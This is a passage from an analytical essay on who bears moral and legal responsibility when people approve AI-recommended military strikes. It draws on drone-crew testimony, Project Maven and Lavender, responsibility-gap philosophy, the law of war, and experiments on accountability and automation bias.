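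Talon Anvil fits poorly with the idea that strikes are careless because responsibility is shared. One identifiable person could order each attack, so staff had less room than usual to assume that somebody else had decided. If the former staff are right, the cell was careless anyway, perhaps because its members wanted results and expected no consequences.

Turning the camera away also destroyed evidence, so the staff may have been protecting themselves from investigators rather than creating a moral buffer against their own feelings. The same people told the newspaper that some pilots had refused to drop bombs on questionable targets, and that members of the cell had sometimes refused to take part in strikes. Those who refused had the distance and shared work that are supposed to dull the conscience, but they still regarded the strikes as partly theirs. They could see the people on the ground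 or knew how the cell had chosen them as targets.

### Former drone crew

Drone crews have been more willing to speak under their own names. In 2012 Brandon Bryant, who had operated a drone's camera and targeting laser, told the German magazine Der Spiegel about a missile strike on a building in Afghanistan. Just before impact he saw what looked like a child walk around the corner. The crew typed a question into the chat, and somebody they didn't know replied that it had been a dog. Bryant didn't believe it. His account rests on memory, but it describes a clear case of an unseen reviewer settling a question officially while a crew member still doubted the answer.

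Other crew members were reassured that many people were watching. James Gonzalez, a drone sensor operator for more than six years, told Coffee or Die that "multiple eyes" had watched every engagement he took part in. He was angry and baffled that the 2021 strike in Kabul had nevertheless killed ten civilians. His confidence may have been justified in his own unit, but people in Cymek's experiments checked less when they had a partner.

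Bennett Miller, an Air Force intelligence analyst, told The New York Times in 2022 about an Afghan man whom another agency had identified as a Taliban financier. Miller's team watched the man for a week as he fed his animals and ate with his family. After the strike, Miller saw the family collect his remains. A week later the financier's name was back on the target list, and Miller realised that they had killed the wrong man. He had not chosen the target or fired the missile, yet he described himself as having killed somebody's father. He could accurately have placed most of the responsibility on the agency, but he still felt responsible himself.

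Cian Westmoreland worked farther from the weapon than most people in a review chain. He was a technician who helped build a communications station in Afghanistan that relayed data for air operations, and his job did not involve watching strikes. He later received a performance report that credited his unit's work with supporting more than 200 enemy deaths, and he has since spoken of his guilt about civilians who may have been among the dead.

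None of these four worked with software that recommended targets, so their accounts are relevant to the effects of distance and shared work, but not to the effects of a machine's authority.

### Early users of Maven

In 2017 Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System, sent its first software to the field to find people and vehicles in drone video. According to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, American special operators in Somalia at first thought the software useless and disconnected it. They found only later, with a contractor's help, that it could sometimes be useful. This counts against the idea that people defer to any machine they are given. The operators seem to have judged the software by its results, which were poor. Lavender's users also trusted it because it seemed to work. The danger is probably greatest when a system is right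 often enough that checking it feels like a waste of time.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, describes a case in which Maven's output led to an attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Detecting a vehicle is different from recommending an attack on it, so it is unclear whether the commander regarded the vehicle as his own target or Maven's.

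The closest thing to testimony about Somalia comes from Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) quotes him telling Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. His comment is about scrutiny, and so about expected blame, but it doesn't show what the people approving strikes felt.

The investigation's figures attracted more attention. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Airwars counts of 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes, while deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Shortly before Maven arrived, the US government had also loosened its rules for Somalia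 and let lower-ranking officers approve attacks. Because the operators had disconnected the software for at least part of this period, the figures are poor evidence of how it affected anyone's judgement.

Existing records may not show which strikes involved AI. In response to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson said the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes. If that is true, even a frank witness might not know whether software had proposed the target.

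### Who speaks to journalists

People who talk about their work are not a random sample. Suppose 50 of a unit's 1,000 staff are deeply troubled by what they did. If five of them and five of the other 950 speak to a journalist, half of those interviewed are deeply troubled, compared with one in twenty across the unit.

The bias in who speaks can favour people who feel pride as well as those who feel guilt. Abraham describes sources at two extremes, those appalled by what they saw and those who were proud of it and saw no reason to keep quiet. Staff who gave the matter little thought have less reason to speak, though theories of diffusion are mostly about them.

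Someone who later regrets a strike has a motive to remember the machine or the commander as having decided it, and someone facing possible prosecution has a stronger one. Anonymity reduces the fear of punishment, but it also prevents colleagues from publicly contradicting a witness and readers from learning what the witness stood to gain. Israeli outlets such as +972 must also submit security stories to the military censor before publication and may not disclose what it removed, so the absence of a detail from the Lavender accounts means little.

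### Trauma among drone crews

If screens and shared work protected drone crews from what they do, one might expect few of them to be traumatised. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for factors such as age and previous deployments, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups. But pilots can lose permission to fly if they report symptoms, so medical records probably miss many cases.

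In 2014 Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that 4.3 per cent of the 1,084 Air Force drone operators who answered their questionnaires had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, lower than the 10 to 18 per cent they cited for troops returning from deployment. In a later survey of 715 operators, published in 2019, the figure was 6.15 per cent. The increase could easily be due to chance, and the diagnostic criteria had changed between the two surveys.

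A small minority of drone crew have serious symptoms, so distance does not make killing painless for everyone. These rates are a much weaker guide to how responsible crews feel. Crews in Nevada face no physical danger, which could explain why they would have a lower rate than deployed troops, whether or not a moral buffer protects them. They also tend to name long hours, shift work and understaffing as their main sources of stress.

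The checklist used to produce the 4.3 per cent figure has no question about guilt or blame. Its successor has a single item that covers blaming either oneself or someone else for what happened. A pilot who blames himself for a child's death could therefore give the same answer as one who blames the intelligence agency, although only the second has displaced responsibility.

Moral injury would be the more relevant measure because it concerns wrongdoing. But it isn't a psychiatric diagnosis and has no agreed threshold, so estimates of its frequency depend heavily on which questionnaire researchers use. Miller's account describes moral injury well but doesn't show how common it is.

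### Whether the buffer fails later

A moral buffer could work when someone approves a strike and fail afterwards. B. found the work easier with Lavender, but he spoke within six months of doing it and may feel differently by now. Miller seems to have accepted the identification until the name reappeared. If his case is typical, a buffer fails when its user learns who died, not simply with time, so it would last indefinitely for the users who never find out.

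This would also explain why moral buffers might fail for people who watch a family come out of the house but work for people who approve the next name on a list. Westmoreland's guilt suggests that watching isn't essential, because a line in a performance report was enough to cause it. Bryant's case suggests that the effect of watching can be hard to undo, because being told that he had seen a dog didn't help him.

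The accounts fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because none comes from someone who approved machine-recommended targets and spoke about it both at the time and years later. Researchers would need to follow people who approved and people who watched the same strikes, ask each of them whose decision it was, and ask again after some had learned the outcome. If the approvers' answers changed only when they learned who had died, an armed force that never told them would be keeping the moral buffer in place, possibly for years.

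## Whether deference to a machine excuses anyone, in law and in ethics

People who approve strikes and never learn who died may never feel responsible for the deaths, but they can still be responsible. Similarly, a driver who hits a cyclist while texting and drives on without noticing feels no guilt, but that doesn't make the driver less to blame.

Philosophers since Aristotle have mostly accepted two excuses for causing harm: the person didn't know what they were doing, or they couldn't have done otherwise. Feeling that somebody else made the decision doesn't meet either condition. A machine's advice can still excuse people if it changes what they know or can do. A reviewer who can't check a recommendation has less control than one who can. She may accurately feel less responsible, but she is excused because she had no means of checking, not because of the feeling.

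An armed force can arrange work so that its staff stop feeling responsible. This might make a reviewer somewhat less blameworthy for failing to check a machine's recommendation, but it makes whoever arranged the work that way more responsible.

### Three people and one false entry

Suppose the strike on the warehouse kills eleven patients, and an investigator establishes what each person knew. A database entry from last winter lists the building as a rocket store, which it stopped being in spring. The system relied on that entry for its 91 per cent figure.

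In this version the analyst never opens the daytime image of people queuing, although it is one click away. She knows from her training that about one nomination in eleven is wrong. The lawyer reads a folder that gives the date of the entry, but doesn't ask whether anyone has looked at the building since. The commander read a memo a month earlier warning that many entries were out of date. He told his staff to get through sixty targets a day anyway, and he approves the list. All three sincerely believe the building holds rockets.

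### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People are then tempted to blame whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson prefers to assess each person's responsibility separately, and his *Designing Responsibility* (2017) gives two tests. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

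The analyst, the lawyer and the commander all meet the first test, because any of them could probably have stopped the strike by pointing out how old the entry was. The fact that a colleague would have approved the target in her place doesn't excuse the analyst. If it did, it would excuse the colleague and everyone else too, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient cause. This closes the gap that Jiang and Naumov found where two offices must agree before a target comes off a list. If both refuse, each refusal counts as a cause, even though neither office could have removed the target alone.

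The second test gives different results for the three people. Ignorance excuses them only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. They can be blamed without having foreseen the particular mistake, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The commander has the weakest excuse, because he had a warning about old entries and then gave his staff a reason to hurry. The analyst looks negligent, since she could have found the mistake with a single click. The lawyer's case depends on whether lawyers in that headquarters are supposed to ask how old the intelligence is. As for compulsion, Thompson observes that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options, and the analyst did have the option of missing her quota.

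Thompson concedes that the individual shares of responsibility may not add up to the harm. Failing to open an image, failing to ask a question and disregarding a memo seem minor beside eleven deaths, and punishing all three people severely would not make their failures any greater. Part of the fault may lie with people who designed the database or left its defects uncorrected. Thompson proposes giving named people the job of finding and correcting such defects, so that it is clear whom to blame if they don't.

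He also criticises inquiries that identify failures in the system but not the individuals responsible. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. An investigator who reported only that the warehouse strike resulted from outdated data would similarly leave out the commander's decision to disregard the memo.

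### Machines that act alone and machines that advise

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible, though someone seemingly should be. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines which learn while in use create such gaps. Normally we blame the operator if a machine works as specified and the manufacturer if it doesn't. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by providing a manual that explains what to expect. But a Mars vehicle might learn from experience which ground is easy to cross, then drive itself into a hole. The operator gave no such command and the programmer could not have predicted what the vehicle would learn, so nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

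In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. Its designers didn't choose the attack, its commander couldn't control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman replies that the ordinary morality of war is enough to settle who is to blame.

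Both arguments depend on the machine acting without anyone approving the particular act. Matthias mentions human approval only in a footnote, about a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Matthias calls having an expert verify each diagnosis a "trivial solution", but says that the program is meant for places without an expert and that nobody would need it if one were always available.

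This reasoning is too hasty when applied to targeting. A program that searches the records of two million people and picks out a few for staff to examine is useful even if they examine every one properly. The footnote does describe what happens when a system picks out more people than its users are willing to examine, but being unwilling to examine them is different from being unable to. If 50 analysts had spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked, they would have finished in four to five months of 40-hour weeks. An army that finds this too slow has chosen speed, and the people who made that choice can be held responsible for it.

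Part of the gap argument holds even when a human approves the recommendation. If the analyst has only the 91 per cent figure and no way to find out what it rests on, her approval adds no knowledge, and she might be blameless. But her superiors would have chosen to rely on recommendations that nobody could check, and errors were a foreseeable result. Responsibility then moves up to them, unless they had good evidence that the system was safe to use in this way.

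### Four gaps or none

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the responsibility gap as new and impossible to close. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the gap is four problems, all of which can also arise in organisations whose machines don't learn.

| Gap | What is missing | Possible form in the warehouse case |
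|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | None of the three had reason to doubt the entry or a way to check it |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The analyst can't tell the lawyer why the building scored 91 per cent |
| Public accountability | Officials who must explain themselves to the public | The armed force says that only its contractor knows how the score works |
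| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The analyst thinks that checking is the estimator's job |

Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with culpability, the responsibility gap that human approval does most to close. The other three gaps can remain no matter how many people approve a strike. The gap in active responsibility is the closest to diffusion of responsibility. Among their examples of it, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe military staff who know that they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or the strength to resist pressure from superiors.

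The word "gap" is slightly misleading for this last problem because it suggests that nobody is to blame. A reviewer who doesn't care enough to open an image has an active responsibility gap, and may be fully culpable because of it.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as two cases. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and machines aren't fit to be blamed, then no responsible party is missing and the demand for somebody to blame is mistaken.

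The first half works well for the warehouse, where the investigator has three people to ask about. The second half is less convincing. It is reasonable to tell a family that nobody is to blame for a lightning strike, but much harder to say this to the families of eleven patients whose building an armed force selected and bombed. Saying so seems to restate the gap more than remove it.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, also doubt that missing knowledge or control is the real problem. People constantly act without full knowledge or control, and if this cancelled responsibility, we could hardly hold anyone responsible for anything. They think Tigard doesn't explain what justifies holding people responsible in such conditions. They justify the practice by arguing that it helps people become more responsible. On this view, blaming the analyst makes sense if it leads her and her colleagues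 to open the images, but blaming only her would teach the commander very little.

Other philosophers accept that nobody will be to blame for some harms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. A bridge may collapse although everyone took proper care, and society accepts this if the risk was as low as technically feasible. The warehouse strike fails even this lenient test, because opening the image was feasible and would have lowered the risk. The comparison is less useful in harder cases, because nobody has settled what proper care involves for a target list the way engineers have for a bridge.

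### The duty to verify

The law of war answers this question in part. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as customary law, which binds them too.

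"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Soldiers under fire can do less than staff who plan a strike over several weeks. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force can't excuse a failure to check by citing time pressure it created itself, for example by adopting software to strike faster. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a moratorium on AI in targeting decisions, and no court has yet applied the principle to such software. But without this principle, a commander could weaken the duty to check by raising the daily quota.

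Speed is sometimes necessary, for example when a crew is about to fire a rocket, but the warehouse would still have been there in the morning. The attackers could feasibly have looked at an available image, so they very probably breached the duty.

Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, and a reasonable commander relies on staff for most facts rather than repeating their work. After reading the memo, however, he would have asked how old the entries were. A breach of Article 57 makes the state responsible under international law but doesn't by itself make anyone a criminal.

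### Reckless, negligent or blameless

A crime usually requires a particular state of mind, such as intent. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to *intentionally* direct an attack against civilians or hospitals. The analyst, the lawyer and the commander all thought they were attacking rockets, so on a strict reading none of them committed this crime.

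Kevin Jon Heller argues that the accountability gap is not new. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank isn't a war criminal either, so he thinks errors by autonomous weapons matter only if they leave more deaths unpunished than human errors do. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the law already has this gap but objects to treating it as inevitable. Bo also thinks Heller makes the wrong comparison, because most military AI works together with people, and human and machine errors are linked. At the warehouse, for example, one person made the entry, the software repeated it and another person believed it.

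Bo expects the mental element to shift from intent towards knowledge and risk, and the prohibited conduct to shift from attacking towards failing to supervise. Courts would then mostly ask whether the harm was foreseeable. This is a forecast, since nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting when Bo wrote. The forecast also does not settle how to classify an operator who trusts a recommendation without checking it.

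Lawyers generally call people reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. People are negligent if they don't notice the risk but a reasonable person in their position would have. The distinction matters because in the *Galić* case (2003), judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but that negligence could not. These definitions give roughly the following results for different versions of the analyst.

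| What the analyst knew and could do | Likely description |
|---|---|
| She had no way to check, and good reason to think the system reliable | Blameless |
| She could open the image, but it never occurred to her that the system might be wrong | Negligent |
| She knew that one nomination in eleven was wrong, and skipped an easy check | Arguably reckless |
| She saw the queue, thought it might be patients, and signed | Reckless |

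Our case, the third row, is the hardest. She knew of a general risk but had no particular reason to doubt this building. Even so, she had no good reason to accept the risk without checking, because checking takes ten seconds. Her defender could say that every reviewer accepts some errors and that 91 per cent is fairly certain, but that is a poor answer when the check is so quick. It would be a decent answer if checking took a week and the rockets were about to be fired.

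Awkwardly, knowing the error rate then makes her look worse than a colleague who never asked about it. Many legal systems limit the advantage of not asking by treating deliberate ignorance much like knowledge. Thompson does the same in ethics by refusing to excuse deliberate ignorance.

Automation bias and diffusion of responsibility also have different legal consequences. An analyst with strong automation bias may never consider that the machine could be wrong. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so she would be negligent at most. An analyst who doubts the target but leaves the question to the estimator is aware of the risk, so she cannot use that defence. She could argue only that it was reasonable to rely on him, which would depend on whether he was supposed to check what the building was.

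The commander faces a further problem because he approves targets in bulk. Suppose he signs a list of 100 targets, each with an independent 91 per cent chance of being correct. The chance that all of them are correct is 0.91¹⁰⁰, or about one in 12,000. He can reasonably believe that any given building on the list is a proper target, but not that all of them are, because about nine will be wrong.

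Under the Rome Statute, people generally intend a consequence if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor might therefore argue that the commander intended to hit some civilian buildings. The argument would probably fail in court, because the crime is directing a particular attack at civilians, and he didn't know which attacks would hit civilian buildings. It is stronger as a moral argument, because he could have found most of the nine errors by having staff check the whole list. The resulting deaths therefore can't be put down to bad luck with one building.

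Bo also warns courts against placing all the responsibility on operators, which would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A person's error can be the almost inevitable result of earlier decisions, which Bo, citing the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, calls a forced error. The analyst's mistake would have been close to forced if she had seen only the score and had only twenty seconds, but it wasn't, because she could open the image with one click.

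An honest mistake can still lead to discipline that ends a career. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that they hadn't known they were firing on a hospital. Military law also has offences, such as dereliction of duty, that don't require intent to harm civilians. Such offences probably fit the analyst and the commander better than a war crime charge does.

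### Why command responsibility may miss the commander

Bo notes that many writers hope to close the gap by holding the commander responsible. In law, "command responsibility" applies only when commanders fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Additional Protocol I applies it to superiors who knew of a crime or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen. The Rome Statute also includes military commanders who *should have known*, a standard close to negligence.

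The commander may escape liability under the doctrine of command responsibility, even though he had a memo about outdated entries. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and if the analyst and the lawyer made honest mistakes, there was no crime for him to prevent or punish. The software can't count as the subordinate because it can't commit a crime. Everyone's reliance on the same false entry therefore protects the commander, who had the best reason to distrust it.

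If the analyst was reckless and the court accepts recklessness as enough, she committed a crime. The commander could then be liable for it if he did nothing despite knowing that his analysts habitually skipped the images. His liability could therefore depend on how the law classifies the conduct of someone several ranks below him.

### What a signature secures

One reason to require human approval is that it leaves somebody to answer for the strike. Investigators know whom to question, the person had the power to refuse, and nobody can say that the machine acted alone. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, applies this view to a difficult case. At 2.47 in the morning, an ally's system recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty of them. The commander didn't build or review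 the system and can't fully audit it, but must answer for the strike under Australian law.

The essay criticizes published Australian doctrine for not specifying what standard the commander must meet. It therefore argues for writing the standard, training people for such moments, and keeping the commander responsible in the meantime. It ends by reminding officers that they can say no.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar (2026) argues that human approval of machine-recommended strikes mostly makes them look legitimate. The title refers to the AI company Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons, a limit that treats human authorisation as the main safeguard. Villar distinguishes control, which includes the power to approve or stop an attack, from judgement, which is working out whether a particular target is lawful in its context. Someone who receives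 a finished target profile may have control but lack the context needed for judgement. The public sees a human in the loop and assumes that someone took due care, which gives the strike a legitimacy that Villar calls illusory.

The distinction is a good one, but Villar goes too far in claiming that machine-generated profiles *prevent* people from getting the context they need. The warehouse's place on the list didn't stop the analyst from opening the image. A commander who approves a folder prepared entirely by people also sees just as little of the building, so the problem isn't specific to machines. Villar would allow systems that present information and leave people to identify targets. That would help the analyst, but the commander would still receive a finished recommendation, from the analyst instead of the machine.

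The two positions are compatible, because having someone to blame doesn't ensure that anyone examined the target. The commander with ninety seconds is answerable even if he can't verify anything in that time. If the target will still be there tomorrow, his duty to verify means he should wait. If he signs anyway, his inability to judge doesn't excuse him, because he knew about it when he signed.

B., an officer, called himself a stamp of approval for Lavender's targets. Even if he was right that the machine had done all the work, he could be responsible for letting later reviewers think that somebody had examined their names.

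## Arrangements that make a reviewer answer for the decision

Later reviewers could not tell from B.'s approval that he had checked little more than a voice. An armed force could require whoever approves a target to make a judgement and defend it afterwards. Whether this prevents errors depends on what the reviewer has to defend, and to whom.

### What people expect questions about

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the same kind of simulated flight and imperfect automated aid as in their study of pairs. Students watched gauges while doing a tracking task. The researchers told four groups that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Each group expected questions about a different aspect: overall performance, response accuracy, response speed or tracking. A fifth group expected no questions.

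Students held accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Students held accountable for speed or tracking did not improve in these ways, presumably because they focused on those tasks instead. An armed force therefore can't just declare its analysts accountable. If superiors ask an analyst every evening how many targets she finished, but never how she knew what was in a building, they are holding her accountable for speed.

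Other experiments were less encouraging. In 1998, many of the same researchers told some airline pilots that they would have to justify their performance, but this made no detectable difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. In Kupfer's hiring experiment, people who expected to explain their decision felt more responsible but did not check more. It isn't clear why the students responded when the pilots and Kupfer's participants did not. The pilots may already have been working as carefully as they could, and Kupfer's reminder stressed legal responsibility rather than a standard such as accuracy.

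### Answering for the process or the outcome

Outcome accountability makes people answer for how a decision turned out, while process accountability makes them answer for how they reached it. An investigator concerned with outcomes would question the analyst only if the warehouse turned out to be a clinic. One concerned with process might ask which images she had opened even if the building was full of rockets.

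Known errors are a poor measure of how carefully an analyst checks targets when few wrongful strikes come to light. Suppose one analyst approves all of 100 nominations, nine of which are wrong, while another checks properly and approves only two of the nine. If each wrongful strike has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the careless analyst has a 39 per cent chance of having no known errors (0.9⁹), and the careful one has a 19 per cent chance of having at least one (1 − 0.9²). An auditor who examines how analysts make decisions doesn't have to wait for errors to be discovered. If the auditor picked 5 per cent of approvals at random, an analyst who approves sixty targets a day would have to answer questions on three of them, on average.

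Process accountability is not always better, though. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Answering for reasoning did make people share knowledge more usefully. But the forecasters could improve because they eventually learned what had happened, and a strike cell can't learn this way if it never finds out who was in the building.

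Either kind of accountability can lead to defensive deference, in which a reviewer agrees with the machine because agreement is easier to defend. Under outcome accountability, this can happen when observers blame people more for harm after overruling a machine than after following it, as in the medical experiments. Under process accountability, it can happen when the procedure treats a high score as sufficient reason to approve. An analyst can then approve a target scored at 91 per cent without further explanation, but would have to explain rejecting it.

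The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they decide that they will have to justify the decision, because afterwards they tend to look for arguments for what they have decided. They must not know what the person questioning them wants to hear. That person should also be well informed, and interested in accuracy and in how people reached their decision.

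B.'s superiors, who shouted for more targets, fail the second condition. An auditor from outside the strike cell who questioned approvals and rejections equally would do much better.

### Fewer deciders, and an owner for each check

Cummings favours keeping the number of people in a weapon decision as small as possible, so that each has fewer colleagues to leave the decision to. The experiments on shared decisions and shared monitoring support this reasoning. But under the redundancy formulas, removing a reviewer reduces errors only if the others become much more careful. Talon Anvil also shows that decisions can still be careless when one identifiable person makes them.

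The proposal makes more sense if it limits who decides rather than who checks. The estimator and the lawyer could keep doing their work on the warehouse without their signatures counting as agreement that it holds rockets. The analyst would then have less reason to assume that three people had confirmed the rockets were there. But the estimator may feel less entitled to speak up when he notices something odd outside his own job.

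Making one named person responsible for each check would address the opposite problem, in which everybody assumes the check is somebody else's job. The best evidence is a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Thomas Moriarty had an accomplice steal a portable radio from a sunbather's blanket on a beach, in front of a stranger. Of the strangers the sunbather had asked to watch the belongings, 95 per cent intervened, compared with 20 per cent of those asked only for a light.

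The strangers could see the thief, but nothing on the analyst's screen draws attention to the clinic. Naming her as the person who establishes the building's current use would give her a duty to look, but she would still need time and recent images. Without them, the armed force would have made her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. Assigning checks to named people also doesn't cover a check that nobody thought to list, and it may encourage everyone else to stop looking. She should therefore also have the authority to delay the strike until she has an answer.

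### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the machine's can't simply adopt the machine's answer, and the record shows any later change of mind. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this arrangement and others in an experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. The interfaces that made people think first, including one that asked for an initial answer, reduced their reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, though people liked the most effective designs least.

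In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. So recording a judgement first can replace deference to the machine with attachment to one's own first answer. It did not make the radiologists slower.

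Hiding the 91 per cent would not make the analyst's judgement independent, because she knows that the system nominated every building on her screen. An armed force could mix in buildings that the system had not nominated. If these made up a fifth of the cases, analysts would review 125 buildings for every 100 nominations. This would be considerable extra work, but the added buildings would also show which analysts approve almost anything.

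### Writing down why

Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons makes it harder for them to approve a target without having a reason. In a 2006 experiment by DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor, auditors who had to justify their judgements took more time and considered more kinds of information than auditors under weaker accountability. They were also more cautious. In auditing, caution usually means investigating more, but a reviewer in a strike cell might think the cautious choice is to agree with the system.

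If only rejections need written reasons, analysts have an incentive to approve. Requiring reasons for approvals too removes that incentive, but three minutes of writing on each of sixty targets a day would take three hours, and analysts would soon have a stock sentence. They could also ask a language model to write the reasons, which would be fluent but might have nothing to do with why they approved.

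It might be better to ask the analyst "What did you look at that the system did not use?" than "Why do you approve?" The analyst could not answer the first question by copying the score, and the answer would let the lawyer and the commander see quickly whether anybody had looked beyond the target folder.

Giving reviewers separate sources builds independent checking into their jobs. It is the only one of these proposals aimed directly at common-cause error, and it would help even if every reviewer already felt fully responsible. In the warehouse case, one reviewer could use recent images and another a current register of medical facilities, with neither relying on the old database entry. Evidence from drug checks and the rail task favours independent checking, although neither tested targeting.

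Separate sources are expensive when they require another satellite pass or a second team with clearance to see intercepted messages. They may also be less separate than they look. A map and an intelligence report may both repeat the same old entry, so somebody has to trace where the information in each came from. In Minab, business listings and public maps would have been a cheap first check.

### Asking people whose decision it was

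*Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) focuses more on whether reviewers are in a position to be responsible than on making them feel responsible. "Bad apples" kill civilians deliberately, and "mad" ones have lost the ability to make decisions in war. "Cooked" apples are decent people whom an armed force has put in an untenable position, for example by surrounding them with software that pushes them towards its assessment, and who may become moral crumple zones as a result.

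An armed force can't tell from a signature whether the person who signed understood the situation or had real control over the choice. Devitt therefore proposes adding decision-responsibility prompts to the critical decision method, an interview technique in which a researcher takes someone back through a difficult decision to find out what they noticed and considered. With these prompts, the researcher also asks who they thought was responsible.

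Interviewers could ask such questions of everyone who worked on the warehouse target, in a rehearsal if not after a real strike. If the analyst said the estimator was checking how the warehouse was used, and the estimator said the analyst was, that would be direct evidence of diffusion of responsibility. Hardly any strike investigation has found such evidence.

The prompts are better suited to finding a bad arrangement than to preventing a bad decision. They also depend on honest answers, and an analyst who admits that she saw the queue and signed anyway has given a prosecutor evidence of recklessness. To get honest answers, an armed force would probably have to keep these interviews separate from discipline, as aviation authorities do with many reports of near misses. That separation is hard to reconcile with the aim of making people answer for what they did.

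### Nurses, an artificial colleague and late consequences

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, compared ways of dividing moral decisions between people and software. Experienced ambulance nurses played doctors in a simulated pandemic. They and a software agent had to assign each patient to intensive care, a hospital ward or home, and there were not enough places for everyone.

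In the first of three team designs, the agent advised and the nurse made every decision. In the second, the nurse and the agent divided the decisions. In the third, the agent decided according to values the nurse had supplied beforehand. The agent could explain how confident it was, which facts had influenced it and why it preferred one option to another.

The nurses felt in control of whether the team behaved morally when they could quickly see the consequences, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences emerged much later. They made little use of the explanations during the task, though they called them useful afterwards. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest time pressure or too much trust in the agent as reasons. Explaining the 91 per cent to an analyst may therefore not make the analyst think harder.

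The study was exploratory and relied on interviews and on nurses thinking aloud, so it can't show how large these effects are. It also can't cleanly separate delay from autonomy, because somebody who sets an agent's values in advance will always see the results later. But the finding fits the accounts of people who felt the weight of a strike only when they learned who had died. Reporting outcomes to everyone who approved a target might therefore keep some of them feeling responsible for the next one, though this would work only for strikes that somebody investigates.

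van der Waa and colleagues treat the experience of control as one of three measures of meaningful human control, alongside whether the team follows ethical rules and whether it acts on the person's values. The other two are essential. Faas and colleagues' pseudo-choices could raise a reviewer's experience of control without giving any.

### What American rules require

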